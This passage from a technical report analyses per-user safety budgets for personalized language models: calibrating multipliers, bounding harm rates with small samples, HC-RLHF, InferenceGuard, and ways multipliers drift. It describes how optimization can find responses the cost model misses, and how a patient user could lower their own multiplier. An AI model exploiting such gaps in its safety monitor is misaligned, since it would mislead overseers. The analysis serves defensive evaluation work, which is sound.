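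On Llama, best-of-20 with the calibrated multiplier gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged, according to separate reward and cost models. It was more helpful than the training method SafeDPO and about as harmless. The word-by-word methods were more harmless but less helpful than the original model. Safe RLHF did best overall, according to both the reward and cost models and GPT-4o-mini, the judge whose ratings hardly changed with λ.

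The multipliers were also somewhat stricter than necessary. For budgets between −3.5 and −4.25, average cost ended up about 0.13 below the budget. Interpolating between the reported results suggests that a λ of about 0.42, instead of 0.6, would have been enough for a budget of −4.

One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-N does not sample from the policy used in the calibration. It always keeps the highest-scoring response, whereas that policy draws responses in proportion to their weights. Chittepu and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. In the two-response example, a user with a gap of 2 has a λ of 2.10, which gives the harmless response the higher score. Best-of-20 would then return a harmful response only if all 20 candidates were harmful, whereas the calibrated policy would return one 10% of the time. At a λ just below 1, best-of-20 would almost always return a harmful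 response. Averaging over thousands of varied prompts smooths out this abrupt switch, but a single user's prompts may be too similar for that. Drawing one of the 20 candidates with probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/β) would follow the calibrated policy more closely.

### One set of responses for many users

LARA needs few changes to handle many users. The following version is this report's own adaptation:

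1. Sample the calibration responses and compute their costs once, for everyone.
2. For each user u, score the stored responses with Rᵤ.
3. Run the binary search with those rewards to find λᵤ.
4. When the user sends a prompt, sample several responses and choose among them with Rᵤ − λᵤC.

The shared set contains 40,000 responses, 20 for each of 2,000 prompts. The computation each user adds depends on the reward model. With the two shared base functions of Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling, the service can store all 80,000 scores in advance. A new user then requires only 40,000 small weighted sums and a search that takes a fraction of a second. With Liu and colleagues' personal adapters, the reward network would have to process all 40,000 responses again for each user.

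The frozen model also prevents a change to one user's multiplier from affecting anyone else's responses. However, the service has to generate 20 responses for every one it sends.

Choosing the prompts for calibration is harder. Using a common set fits the multiplier to a user's reward but doesn't account for what that user asks about. The adviser to drug users in the previous section had a reward gap of 0 and sent prompts for which 99.9% of the reference model's responses counted as harmful. If half the reference responses to the common prompts are harmful, calibration gives this adviser a multiplier of 1.10, but their own prompts require 4.55. At 1.10, about 99% of the responses they receive would still count as harmful.

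Calibrating on the adviser's own prompts would reveal the problem but not solve it. On 98% of those prompts, a sample of 20 responses would contain no harmless one, so no weighting of the sample could select one. The search would find no multiplier that meets the budget, and the service would have to sample far more responses or use a fallback.

### How much data a multiplier needs

Chittepu and colleagues prove a limit on the error in λ. Let λ̂ be the estimate and λ* the true optimum. With probability at least 1 − δ:

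|λ̂ − λ*| ≤ ε/μ, where ε = 2c_max·√(2·ln(2(N + 1)/δ)/N) + c_max²·Λ/(βN) + B_K

Here c_max is the largest possible magnitude of a cost, and ε bounds the error in the estimated average cost. The curvature μ is the smallest value of the dual function's second derivative in the search interval. Dividing by μ converts an error in cost into an error in λ. Where the curvature is low, cost barely changes with λ, so a small error in cost can shift the estimate of λ a lot.

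The term with the square root is the error from using N prompts instead of all possible prompts. For costs between −1 and 1 and 95% confidence, it is about 1.64 for 20 prompts, 0.21 for 2,000 and 0.07 for 20,000. The next term, c_max²·Λ/(βN), accounts for the gaps between the values of λ in the finite grid used in the proof. With Λ = 5 and β = 1, it is 0.25 for 20 prompts and 0.0025 for 2,000.

B_K is the error from using K responses per prompt:

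B_K = (c_max/√K)·(W + W²/2)

W is the ratio of the largest possible weight of a response to the smallest, and equals exp(2(r_max + Λ·c_max)/β), where r_max is the largest possible absolute value of a reward. If rewards also lie between −1 and 1, W is about 163,000, and B_K is about 3 billion for 20 responses. An estimate of an average cost between −1 and 1 can be off by at most 2, so the complete bound gives no information at these settings. It proves that the estimate converges as N and K grow, but an engineer cannot use it to decide how many prompts to collect.

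The bound is large because it covers the worst distribution of rewards and costs that its assumptions allow. A rough estimate for a more ordinary user is far smaller. Suppose a user's average cost at the optimum is −0.8, with individual responses costing −1 or +1, and the expected cost varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. If β is 1, the curvature at the optimum is 0.27. The last column below uses the normal approximation and ignores the error from sampling a limited number of responses.

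| Prompts (N) | Prompt term of the bound | Same term divided by 0.27 | Rough 95% error in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.64 | 6.1 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 20,000 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Even the third column makes the theorem look better than it is, because the theorem uses the lowest curvature in the whole interval. For the user with a gap of 2 and a search from 0 to 5, that curvature is only about 0.0013.

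Under the rough estimate, 20 of a user's prompts are enough for a usable first guess at λ. If that guess is 0.49 too low, the share of harmful responses rises from 10% to about 17%.

Setting the multiplier too low is more serious than setting it too high. For the user with a gap of 2, a multiplier that is 1 too low raises the harmful share from 10% to 45%, while one that is 1 too high lowers it to 1.5%. It therefore makes sense to err on the high side. Chittepu and colleagues do this with the bootstrap. They resample the calibration prompts with replacement 10,000 times, recompute λ each time, and take the 97.5th percentile of the estimates. They present this as a heuristic without a guarantee.

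In a per-user system, this rule would give new users a stricter multiplier and relax it as their prompts accumulate. That seems a sensible default, although it makes the assistant least flexible for new users. The 10,000 estimates took about two minutes. At that rate, a million users would take almost four years on one machine, so a large service would have to use fewer draws or many machines.

Chittepu and colleagues intend the high percentile to protect against differences between calibration and deployment prompts. It can do so only by leaving some slack, because resampling the same prompts measures the noise in that set and reveals nothing about the kinds of prompts missing from it. In the drug adviser's case, a bootstrap over the common prompts would produce a narrow range around the wrong multiplier.

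### When one network serves everyone

A company may prefer to train a single network that takes a description of the user as input. This avoids both separate models and the 20 candidate responses. But users then share the network's weights, so the company can no longer optimize each user's policy independently. Raising one user's multiplier may make the network more cautious with others, whose multipliers then need to change too.

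In the extreme case, the network ignores the description. It can then learn only one policy for the three users with gaps of 0, 2 and 6, and that policy depends on their average gap and average multiplier. If the users send the same prompts and are weighted equally, any three multipliers that average 2.43 give every user harmful responses 10% of the time. Real networks fall somewhere between this case and full separation.

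Zhang and colleagues analyze the error that arises when a network can't represent every policy exactly. They define a parametrization gap ν such that, for every possible policy, some setting of the network's weights comes within ν of it on every prompt, both in its probabilities and in its KL divergence from the reference model. They prove that the best objective value is off by at most an amount proportional to ν, and the constraint by at most an amount proportional to √ν. If ν is 0.01, √ν is 0.1, so even a network that represents policies quite accurately can miss its constraint noticeably. The constants in these bounds grow with the multipliers. Nobody has measured ν for personalized models, where it would have to hold for every user, including the most unusual.

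Their method, Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization (CAID), corrects λ using the network's actual behavior. Written for a cost budget, the update is:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(E[C] − τ))

The expected cost comes from the current network's responses, and η is the step size. After each update to λ, the network trains on R − λC with the new value. Zhang and colleagues started λ at the one-shot solution and gave both methods the same number of passes through the training data. Their method met the safety margins more closely than the one-shot method and produced more helpful models at the same level of safety.

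This advantage appeared in the experiments, but the theory does not predict it. For similar multipliers, the bound on constraint error is tighter for the one-shot method. The comparison used a single 7-billion-parameter model and the same cost model for training and evaluation. Still, correcting a prediction by measuring the trained network is a sound idea, and the results are consistent with it.

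Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with two multipliers, one for harmlessness and one for humor. Across 14 combinations of targets, the model generally met both constraints. Its gain in helpfulness shrank from 1.11 when both targets were 0.2 to −0.02 when both were 1.0. A single network can apparently respond to more than one multiplier, but both constraints applied to the whole population, and the experiment did not test whether a network can respond to a thousand multipliers.

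Measurement would take the most computation at that scale. In the single-constraint experiment, each update of λ used 64 responses to each of 600 prompts, or 38,400 in total. Collecting as many for each of 1,000 users would take 38.4 million responses per update. It would take less computation to calibrate each λᵤ in advance from the stored responses, train the network once, and then measure only groups of similar users, correcting the multipliers of any group that exceeds its budget. A group's correction could still be wrong for an unusual member.

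Another way to save resources is to train fewer models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* first uses DPO to train a language model on helpfulness comparisons. It then uses the change in that model's probabilities relative to the reference model as the reward, so a second round of training on harm comparisons needs neither a separate reward model nor a cost model. With a fixed λ, the resulting models scored below Beaver-v3 on the Safe RLHF test prompts but above every competing model tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The version that adapts λ took less than an hour of additional training on four processors, but it needed a cost model to measure violations.

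The method does not suit personal rewards well. It would need a reward-trained language model for each user, and few users supply enough comparisons to train one. Its loss also divides by λ, so it is undefined for users whose constraint is slack and whose multiplier is zero. For those users, a service could skip the second round and keep the reward-trained model.

### Predicting the multiplier from a profile

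A service could also train a small network to predict λᵤ from a user's features, such as an inferred profile or the weights of their reward model. It would calibrate multipliers for a sample of users and fit the network to them. New users would then get a multiplier immediately. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* similarly uses a network to predict a multiplier for each state.

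Such a network may fit rare users worst. Suppose 99 users in 100 have a reward gap of 0 and one has a gap of 6, and the features do not distinguish them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their multipliers, 1.13. This is close to the correct value of 1.10 for the 99, but the other user needs 4.10 and would receive harmful responses 98% of the time. The root-mean-square prediction error would be only 0.3, so this common measure of accuracy would not reveal the failure.

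Better features help only if the training sample includes enough unusual users. The service could sample unusual users more often, or train the network to predict a high percentile of λ, though this would treat everyone who resembles them more strictly. It could also use the prediction as a temporary value until the binary search has run on the user's own reward model.

When rewards have a simple form, the service can compute a table of multipliers instead of learning to predict them. With two base functions and a shared set of prompts, λᵤ depends only on the user's two weights. The service could run the binary search on a grid of 100 values for each weight, which takes 10,000 searches, and interpolate for any user. The grid would cover rare combinations of weights as densely as common ones. The multipliers would still be calibrated to the shared prompts, so someone who asks mostly about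 a dangerous subject would need a separate calibration.

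## Testing one user's constraint on little data

A multiplier calculated for one user is an estimate, so a service also needs evidence that the responses this user receives stay within budget. Three kinds of data are relevant. The user's comparisons between responses train the personal reward model, but there may be only a dozen. The user's prompts are more plentiful, perhaps a hundred a month, but most are harmless questions, and a provider learns little about safety from them. Prompts that could lead to harm are more useful, but an ordinary user may send only a few.

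### What a provider can test without the user

The provider can test the safety of a user's policy even when the user has supplied few comparisons. The reward model is then uncertain, but once the provider has fitted a reward and chosen a multiplier, the policy is fixed, even if the reward describes the user's tastes badly. The provider can run that policy on a common set of risky prompts and score the responses with the shared cost model, without more data from the user.

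If the service chooses among a frozen model's responses, the test adds little work per user, because the same stored responses serve every user, as in calibration. The test prompts must differ from those used to set the multiplier, because a multiplier tends to look better on the prompts it was fitted to than on others.

Such a test measures the harm rate on the common prompts. The rate on the user's own future prompts stays unknown, and it may be much higher for someone like the adviser on safer drug use. The test can therefore detect harm caused by an extreme reward, but not harm that arises because the user asks about an unusual subject.

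### How many harmless responses are enough

Suppose a policy gives a harmful response to a randomly drawn risky prompt with probability p. The chance of seeing no harmful response in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 trials without a harmful response, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful responses is 9.5%. A bound of 1% needs 299 such trials, or 473 if one response is harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which also applies to samples that contain harmful responses.

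The table gives the number of trials needed to support each bound if every trial is harmless. The third column assumes a user sends five risky prompts a month, and the last column applies to a million users tested together.

| Upper bound on the harm rate | Trials for one user | Months to collect from that user | Trials per user for a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 3 | 76 |
| 10% | 29 | 6 | 160 |
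| 5% | 59 | 12 | 328 |
| 1% | 299 | 60 | 1,673 |

With the user's own prompts, a loose cap can be tested within months, but a strict one takes years, during which the user's interests will probably change.

Generating several responses to each prompt does not solve this. Suppose a policy always gives a harmful response to some prompts and never to others. Fifteen responses to each of 20 prompts make 300 responses, but only 20 independent observations of the user's prompts. If all the responses are harmless, the upper bound is 13.9%, not the 1% that 300 independent observations would give. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate users, notes a similar limit in its audit, which repeatedly sampled one fixed profile instead of different users.

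Sampling repeated responses is still useful for studying a single dangerous prompt. Nazeri and colleagues bound the probability that a model responds harmfully to a fixed prompt. Their main method searches for likely harmful continuations and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound even when ordinary sampling finds no harmful responses. This bound can prove that responding to one prompt is too risky, but not that a user's constraint holds.

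### Testing a million users

A test with 95% confidence has at most a 5% chance of passing a policy that exceeds its limit. If 10,000 of a million users have such policies, up to 500 of them will pass on average. A provider who wants at most a 5% chance of even one false pass can divide the 5% by the number of tests, which allows each user's test a 0.000005% chance. This correction relies on the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, and it holds even if every user's test uses the same prompts.

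With a million users instead of one, the correction raises the number of harmless trials needed for a 1% bound from 299 to about 1,670. The increase is less than sixfold because the required number grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Running 1,670 trials is easy on common prompts with stored responses, but a user who sends five risky prompts a month would take almost 28 years to supply that many.

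*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the same combination to a different problem. It tests many candidate instructions for a language model that screens for attacks, computes a Clopper-Pearson bound on the share of attacks the model misses with each instruction, and corrects for the number of candidates. If no candidate qualifies, the method abstains.

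A provider needs the full correction only if it promises that every user's responses are within the limit. If it promises each user that their own responses are within the limit with 95% confidence, the ordinary test for each user is enough. The promise about every user makes much more sense for limits on instructions that could kill people than for limits on crude jokes.

Each update to a user's reward model changes the policy, so the constraint also has to be tested again after each update. If the provider tests monthly for a year and accepts a 5% chance of any false pass across all twelve tests, each test needs 546 trials without a harmful response to bound the harm rate at 1%. The provider could reuse the same prompts only if nobody adjusted the multiplier in response to earlier results.

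A provider might instead want to show that personalization has barely raised a user's harm rate above that of a common policy, which takes more data. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* calculates that measuring a difference between two rates near 5% to within 1.5 percentage points takes 1,622 trials of each policy.

### Training a model to pass its test

A policy whose multiplier holds it exactly at the budget will nearly always fail the test. If the budget allows 10% harmful responses and the true rate is 10%, a test with 95% confidence passes the policy at most 5% of the time. Even a policy with a true rate of 5% has only a 23% chance of passing a test that requires 29 trials without a harmful response. A longer test that allows a few harmful responses gives such a policy a better chance, but it takes about 180 trials to raise that chance to 80%. The service therefore has to aim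 below the budget, by a larger margin when it has less test data.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* builds such a margin into training. Its method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

1. Set aside some of the prompts for a final test.
2. Train on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus K standard deviations to be at most τ.
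3. Run the trained model on the held-out prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost. Return the model if the bound is at most τ, and otherwise report "No Solution Found".

The margin K has two parts, one for the batches used in training and one for the final test. The second part is 2t/√m, where m is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in an estimated standard deviation. The researchers chose the factor of 2 because it balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

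In the two-response example, a budget of −0.8 sets a target of 10% harmful responses. At the researchers' permitted failure probability of 10%, the second part of K alone lowers this target to about 9% with 4,000 test prompts and to 2.5% with 30. For a user with a reward gap of 2, the multiplier rises from 2.10 to 2.17 with 4,000 prompts and to 2.83 with 30. If HC-RLHF were applied to individuals, it would be stricter with people who have little test data, as would the bootstrap rule for setting multipliers.

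The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times, each time on 1,000 resampled prompts, with a budget of 0 and a permitted failure probability of 10%. Every model passed its test, and none exceeded the budget on a large separate dataset. With no failures in 30 runs, the formula above gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure probability, so the experiment is only just large enough to support the 10% limit. Because every model passed, the experiment also gives little evidence about how often the method would return no model when the budget is hard to meet.

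A second experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B on 72,000 prompts and kept 4,000 for the test. HC-RLHF met all five budgets (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each budget was tried in a single run. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the HC-RLHF model's response for harmlessness in 46% of cases and the Safe RLHF model's in 29%, with the rest tied. For helpfulness, the figures were 55% and 30%. The pessimistic constraint seems to work, but the experiments do not show whether it works better than giving Safe RLHF a stricter budget.

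The formal guarantee covers average cost, so it still allows safety compensation. It also holds only if the mix of prompts is the same in the test and in deployment. HC-RLHF, like LARA, trains its cost model without safety labels, so a budget of 0 does not correspond to a known level of harm.

For individual users, a more important assumption is that the sample average follows a normal distribution, because the main method's upper bound is exact only in that case. This is a reasonable approximation with thousands of prompts, but it can fail badly with 30. If all 30 responses in the two-response example are harmless, every cost is −1 and the standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound is also −1. That would mean the policy never responds harmfully, while the exact bound allows a harm rate of up to 9.5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against normal approximations when an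 evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly.

The HC-RLHF paper offers an alternative bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range of possible costs. It is valid for small samples but very loose. With 30 harmless responses, its 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 22%, and lowering that to 1% would take about 15,000 harmless responses, compared with 299 for the exact binomial bound. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) compares the two kinds of bound and describes the exact binomial one as often more suitable for small samples. For one user, counting harmful responses and using the exact bound is the better choice.

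### When a user's policy fails

Returning no model is tolerable for a whole population because the developer can keep the old one. In HC-RLHF, "No Solution Found" is safe by definition, and the practitioner decides what to do next, which may be to go back to a base model. But a user still needs a response, and the base model isn't necessarily safe. In the two-response example, the reference model is harmful half the time, so using it could be far worse than using the policy that narrowly failed the test.

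A better fallback is a policy without personalization, trained with a shared reward and a high multiplier. Everyone who sends the same prompt gets responses from the same distribution, so the provider can test this policy once on thousands of common prompts. A user whose personal policy fails would lose personalization but keep a working assistant. The provider could also use the fallback only for risky prompts and continue to personalize answers to others, such as questions about recipes.

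Some users' policies would fail the test because they are too harmful, and others only because the provider had too few trials. If the test uses people's own prompts, almost every new user's policy would fail for lack of trials. The provider should not treat a failed test as evidence about the person, and it should record whether it found harm or had too little data.

The provider must also avoid repeating the test until the user's policy passes. A policy with a 5% chance of wrongly passing each test has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 independent attempts.

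### Borrowing data from other users

Statisticians usually deal with small samples by pooling, which pulls each person's estimate towards the population average. The less data a person has, the stronger the pull. Suppose the average harm rate on risky prompts is 2%, and the provider gives this average the same weight as 100 earlier trials, two of them harmful. For a user with k harmful responses in n trials, the pooled estimate is:

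(2 + k) / (100 + n)

Now suppose 999 users in 1,000 have a true rate of 2% and one has a true rate of 40%, with 20 trials each. A typical user who happens to get one harmful response has a raw rate of 5% and a pooled estimate of 2.5%, much closer to the true rate. If the exceptional user gets eight harmful responses, their raw rate matches their true rate of 40%, but their pooled estimate is 8.3%. Under a budget of 10%, the service would conclude that this user's policy was safe.

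Pooling lowers the root-mean-square error across the population from 3.1 percentage points to 1.1. As with multipliers predicted from a profile, that figure doesn't reflect the failure for the exceptional user. If this user continues to get harmful responses 40% of the time, the pooled estimate of their rate passes 10% after 27 trials and 20% only after 90. At five risky prompts a month, 90 trials take a year and a half.

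The assumed population is partly at fault, because giving the average a weight of 100 trials treats a rate of 40% as practically impossible. A provider who instead assumed two kinds of user, with rates of 2% and 40% in the proportions above, would respond much faster. After three harmful responses in five trials, the odds would be 3 to 1 that the user belonged to the 40% group. But the provider would have to know about this rare group beforehand and describe it roughly correctly. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) makes the general point that accurate estimation under a model's assumptions does not give valid confidence intervals unless someone can verify those assumptions.

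Pooling is therefore useful for making an initial guess at a user's harm rate and choosing which users to test first, but the decision to pass a user should rest on that user's own trials.

### Limits on guarantees for individuals

Could a better method guarantee safety for each individual without assumptions about the population? *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies this question for prediction intervals. In its example, a doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for everyone else. A patient would prefer a range with a 95% chance of being right for someone with exactly their characteristics.

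No useful method can promise this without assumptions. When features vary continuously, as exact measurements do, the doctor will probably never have seen another patient with the same values, and the data cannot rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at those exact values. Any intervals that keep this promise have infinite expected length for almost all such patients.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, 95% accuracy within every group that makes up at least a given share of the population. For groups of at least 10%, a provider can meet this guarantee by requiring 99.5% accuracy overall, because even if all the errors fall in one such group, they affect at most 5% of its members. The researchers prove that no method can do substantially better than this crude approach if it must protect every possible group.

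The same calculation applies to harm rates. If every user counts equally and the average harm rate is at most 0.1%, no group containing 1% of users can have a rate above 10%. Guaranteeing the same 10% limit for each of a million users requires an average of at most 0.00001%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million trials without a single harmful response. A provider with per-user caps of 10% would almost never see such a result, because those caps allow a much higher average.

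These theorems concern prediction intervals, but a user's harm rate is closely related. It is the probability of a yes-or-no outcome for a person with given features. Barber (2020) studies confidence intervals for this kind of probability in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reports that Barber's paper and two later ones prove similar impossibility results for averages and medians.

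The impossibility does not apply to feature values that occur repeatedly, such as the identity of a returning user with an account. The provider can collect many trials for that user, and the binomial bound then holds without any assumption about other users. The theorems rule out inferring a guarantee for someone with no trials from data on people who merely seem similar.

A provider can make promises about groups if it fixes the groups in advance and keeps them simple enough for the amount of data. It could use age bands or broad subjects, but not every conceivable combination of traits. Like a population budget, a group promise covers only an average, so it can hold even when one user has a very high harm rate.

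### A budget for each response

A provider could avoid estimating a user's harm rate by limiting the harm in each response. If every response stays within the limit, so does every user's average, whatever they ask. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with InferenceGuard, a method that leaves the language model unchanged and controls how it generates responses.

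Each response starts with a safety budget, and the system subtracts the cost of the text as the model writes it. While some budget is left, the system scores a continuation by how well it does the task. Once the budget runs out, the continuation gets a penalty too large for any amount of helpfulness to offset. The system therefore doesn't need a Lagrange multiplier.

The system builds a response by generating many continuations of 32 tokens (words or parts of words), keeping the best quarter and extending those. A small separate network, the critic, uses the language model's internal state to predict whether a partial response will finish within budget and how helpful it will be. If every continuation looks unsafe, the system tries again and avoids the tokens it just used in the same positions.

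Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this problem is safe with probability 1 if its expected penalty is finite. In the ideal problem, the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite, so any chance of exceeding it would make the expected penalty infinite. They assume that a safe policy exists and that costs are never negative, although many of the average costs in the experiments are below zero. The theorem applies to the ideal solution, not to the limited search the system performs.

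The researchers tested InferenceGuard on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with a budget of 10 for each response. The table compares it with the unmodified models and with beam search. Beam search also extends the best partial responses, but here it scored them with a fixed multiplier of 5.

| Model | Method | Responses within budget | Average cost | Average reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
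| Alpaca-7B | Unmodified | 29.47% | 1.33 | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Beam search with multiplier | 52.43% | −1.28 | 6.69 | 60 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | −1.01 | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver-v3 | Unmodified | 75.89% | −2.89 | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver-v3 | Beam search with multiplier | 87.35% | −4.21 | 8.63 | 64 |
| Beaver-v3 | InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | −2.94 | 10.27 | 39 |

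On both models, beam search had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard but kept fewer responses within budget. A fixed multiplier rewards responses for being much safer than necessary, while InferenceGuard only checks that each one is safe enough. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers did not calibrate their multipliers to a budget.

On Alpaca-7B, almost 9% of responses still exceeded the budget, so the theorem's guarantee did not hold for the practical system. These failures could occur mostly for users with difficult prompts, and the provider would then again have to estimate each user's failure rate. Refusing whenever the search finds no acceptable response would prevent these failures, at least by the cost model's scores, but people who ask about sensitive subjects would get many refusals.

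InferenceGuard's other drawback is its running time, which was about 65 times that of unmodified Alpaca-7B and 32 times that of unmodified Beaver-v3. A service could save some of this time by using the search only for risky prompts.

InferenceGuard has no personal rewards, but adding them looks straightforward. A user's reward would rank only the responses that stay within budget, so even a strong preference could not lead the service to choose a more harmful response that exceeds it. The critic would need to predict each user's reward instead of a common one. The service would also lose the flexibility of a budget on average cost, which allows a novelist, for example, to occasionally receive a high-cost response.

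### Harm that the cost model misses

All of these tests count a response as harmful only if the cost model, or some other judge, labels it harmful. Nazeri and colleagues, for instance, assume an oracle that labels every output, and their bounds hold relative to its labels. More samples make the estimate of the measured rate more precise, but they cannot reduce the judge's errors.

Suppose a cost model misjudges 14% of responses, about the error rate of Dai and colleagues' unified model, and errs equally often on harmful and harmless ones. Suppose also that half of a reference model's responses are harmful, and that a filter removes every response with a positive cost. The cost model would rate none of the remaining responses as harmful, and a million trials would put the upper bound on the measured rate at 0.0003%. But 14% of those responses would actually be harmful.

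Personal rewards can make this much worse. If all the responses that pass have the same cost, the multiplier affects them equally, so only the reward and the KL penalty determine which ones the user gets. With β at 1, a user would receive harmful responses 14% of the time with a reward gap of 0, 55% with a gap of 2, and more than 98% with a gap of 6. The measured harm rate would be zero in all three cases. Real errors are unlikely to be so regular, but optimizing for a user who prefers harmful responses will tend to find the ones that the cost model misses.

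Detecting this requires an independent judgement, which in practice means having people read responses. Bounding one user's true rate at 1% would again take 299 harmless responses, this time each labelled by a person. No service could afford that for a million users. A service could instead label a random sample to estimate the error across the population, and a second sample from users with large reward gaps, where the cost model's mistakes do the most damage.

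## How per-user multipliers come to relax

A user's policy can pass a safety test and later exceed its budget because the user's multiplier has since fallen. But a falling multiplier is often correct. In the two-response example, a user with a reward gap of −4 gets harmful responses 1.8% of the time without any penalty, well below the 10% that a budget of −0.8 allows. The constraint is slack, so the optimal multiplier is zero. Holding it at 1 would lower the harmful rate to 0.2% but also penalize useful answers whose cost the cost model overestimates.

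A drop in a user's multiplier λ while the measured cost is within budget is a fault only if the measurement misses harm that matters. When the measured cost exceeds the budget, λ should rise, and if it falls or stops rising, it no longer enforces the constraint. Either fault can affect a few users without visibly changing the population's average cost.

### When risky prompts are rare

Recipe questions can lower a user's average cost until the constraint is slack, even if every risky prompt gets a harmful response. The multiplier shrinks gradually as risky prompts become rarer. Suppose some of a user's prompts are risky and work like the two-response example, while every response to the rest has a cost of −1. A budget of −0.8 still allows 10% of all responses to be harmful, but the harmful ones are now all responses to risky prompts.

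| Risky share of prompts | λ, gap of 2 | Harmful responses to risky prompts, gap of 2 | λ, gap of 6 | Harmful responses to risky prompts, gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.10 | 10% | 4.10 | 10% |
| 50% | 1.69 | 20% | 3.69 | 20% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 50% | 3.00 | 50% |
| 10% | 0 | 88% | 0 | 99.8% |

Every multiplier in the table is optimal for the constraint as written, but the constraint is flawed because it averages over prompts that are very unlikely to lead to harm.

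A low multiplier causes further trouble when the user's prompts change. Safe RLHF's update multiplies λ by exp(α·λ·J_C), where J_C is the average cost minus the budget. As long as each step is small, this means:

1/λₖ₊₁ ≈ 1/λₖ − α·J_C

With a learning rate of 0.04 and costs 3 below the budget, each update adds about 0.12 to 1/λ, so fifty updates take λ from 1 to about 0.14. If costs then rise to 3 above the budget, returning λ to 1 takes slightly more than 50 updates. If they rise to only 1 above, it takes about 150. After 500 updates with costs 3 below the budget, λ would be about 0.016, and returning it to 1 would take roughly 500 updates with costs 3 above.

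The inverse of λ is in effect a running total of how far costs have been below the budget, and it never drops old entries. This matters less for a shared multiplier, which changes at every training step. If a service updates a personal multiplier after every ten responses, and the user sends 100 prompts a month, 50 updates take five months. A patient attacker could also build up a long harmless record.

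The additive update that Zhang and colleagues use for a whole population depends less on past updates. It adds a multiple of J_C to λ, which cannot fall below zero. With a step size of 0.04 and the same costs, λ falls from 1 to zero in nine updates, so protection disappears sooner. But λ also returns to 1 in nine updates, whether the harmless period lasted a month or a year. For individual users, this faster recovery seems more valuable than a slower decline. Recomputing λ by binary search on recent prompts removes that dependence altogether, but not the dilution.

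### Training in the wrong direction

A simple programming mistake can also drive a multiplier to zero. The language model is trained to minimize the loss −J_R + λ·J_C, whose derivative with respect to λ is J_C. If the optimizer also minimizes this loss over λ, then λ falls whenever J_C is positive, meaning the user exceeds the budget. Dai and colleagues avoid this by minimizing over the language model's parameters and maximizing over λ.

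For the user with a gap of 6 and a multiplier of 1, almost all responses are harmful, so J_C is about 1.8. With a step size of 0.04, moving λ in the wrong direction removes the penalty within 15 updates. For a user whose constraint is slack, J_C is negative, and the same mistake raises λ without limit.

With one shared multiplier, an engineer would probably notice the mistake, because harm would rise across the whole system. Per-user multipliers can hide it. If most users' constraints are slack, most multipliers rise, and so does their average. Judging by that average, the system would seem to be getting stricter, even though the multipliers were falling for the users who most needed a penalty.

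The mistake is easy to make when a neural network predicts λ from a user's profile, because an engineer may train that network and the language model with the same optimizer. Reversing the sign of the multiplier network's gradient fixes this, provided the loss is the plain one above.

Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ creates another trap. The derivative of −(R − λC)/(1 + λ) with respect to λ is:

(R + C) / (1 + λ)²

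The sign of this expression depends on the reward as well as the cost, and the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary. If one user's rewards centered on −5, gradient ascent would lower that user's λ even if their average cost were +4. Dai and colleagues' update does not have this problem because it computes the change in λ from J_C alone.

### Upper limits on the multiplier

Engineers set an upper limit on λ because it would otherwise grow forever when no available response is safe enough. Peng and colleagues' RePO has a maximum multiplier, and the binary search in LARA runs only up to a chosen value Λ. But when a user needs a multiplier above Λ, the search ends at Λ, and the service may treat Λ as the solution.

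In the two-response example with a budget of −0.8, a multiplier limited to Λ can meet the budget only for reward gaps up to 2Λ − ln 9, which is 3.80 when Λ is 3. At that limit, a user with a gap of 6 gets harmful responses half the time, and one with a gap of 8 gets them 88% of the time.

The limit can also start to matter when something else changes, such as the regularization of the reward model. In an earlier example, weakening it from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the fitted gap from 3.9 to 5.8, although the user's answers stayed the same. With a limit of 3.5, the user would meet the budget before this change but get 23% harmful responses after it.

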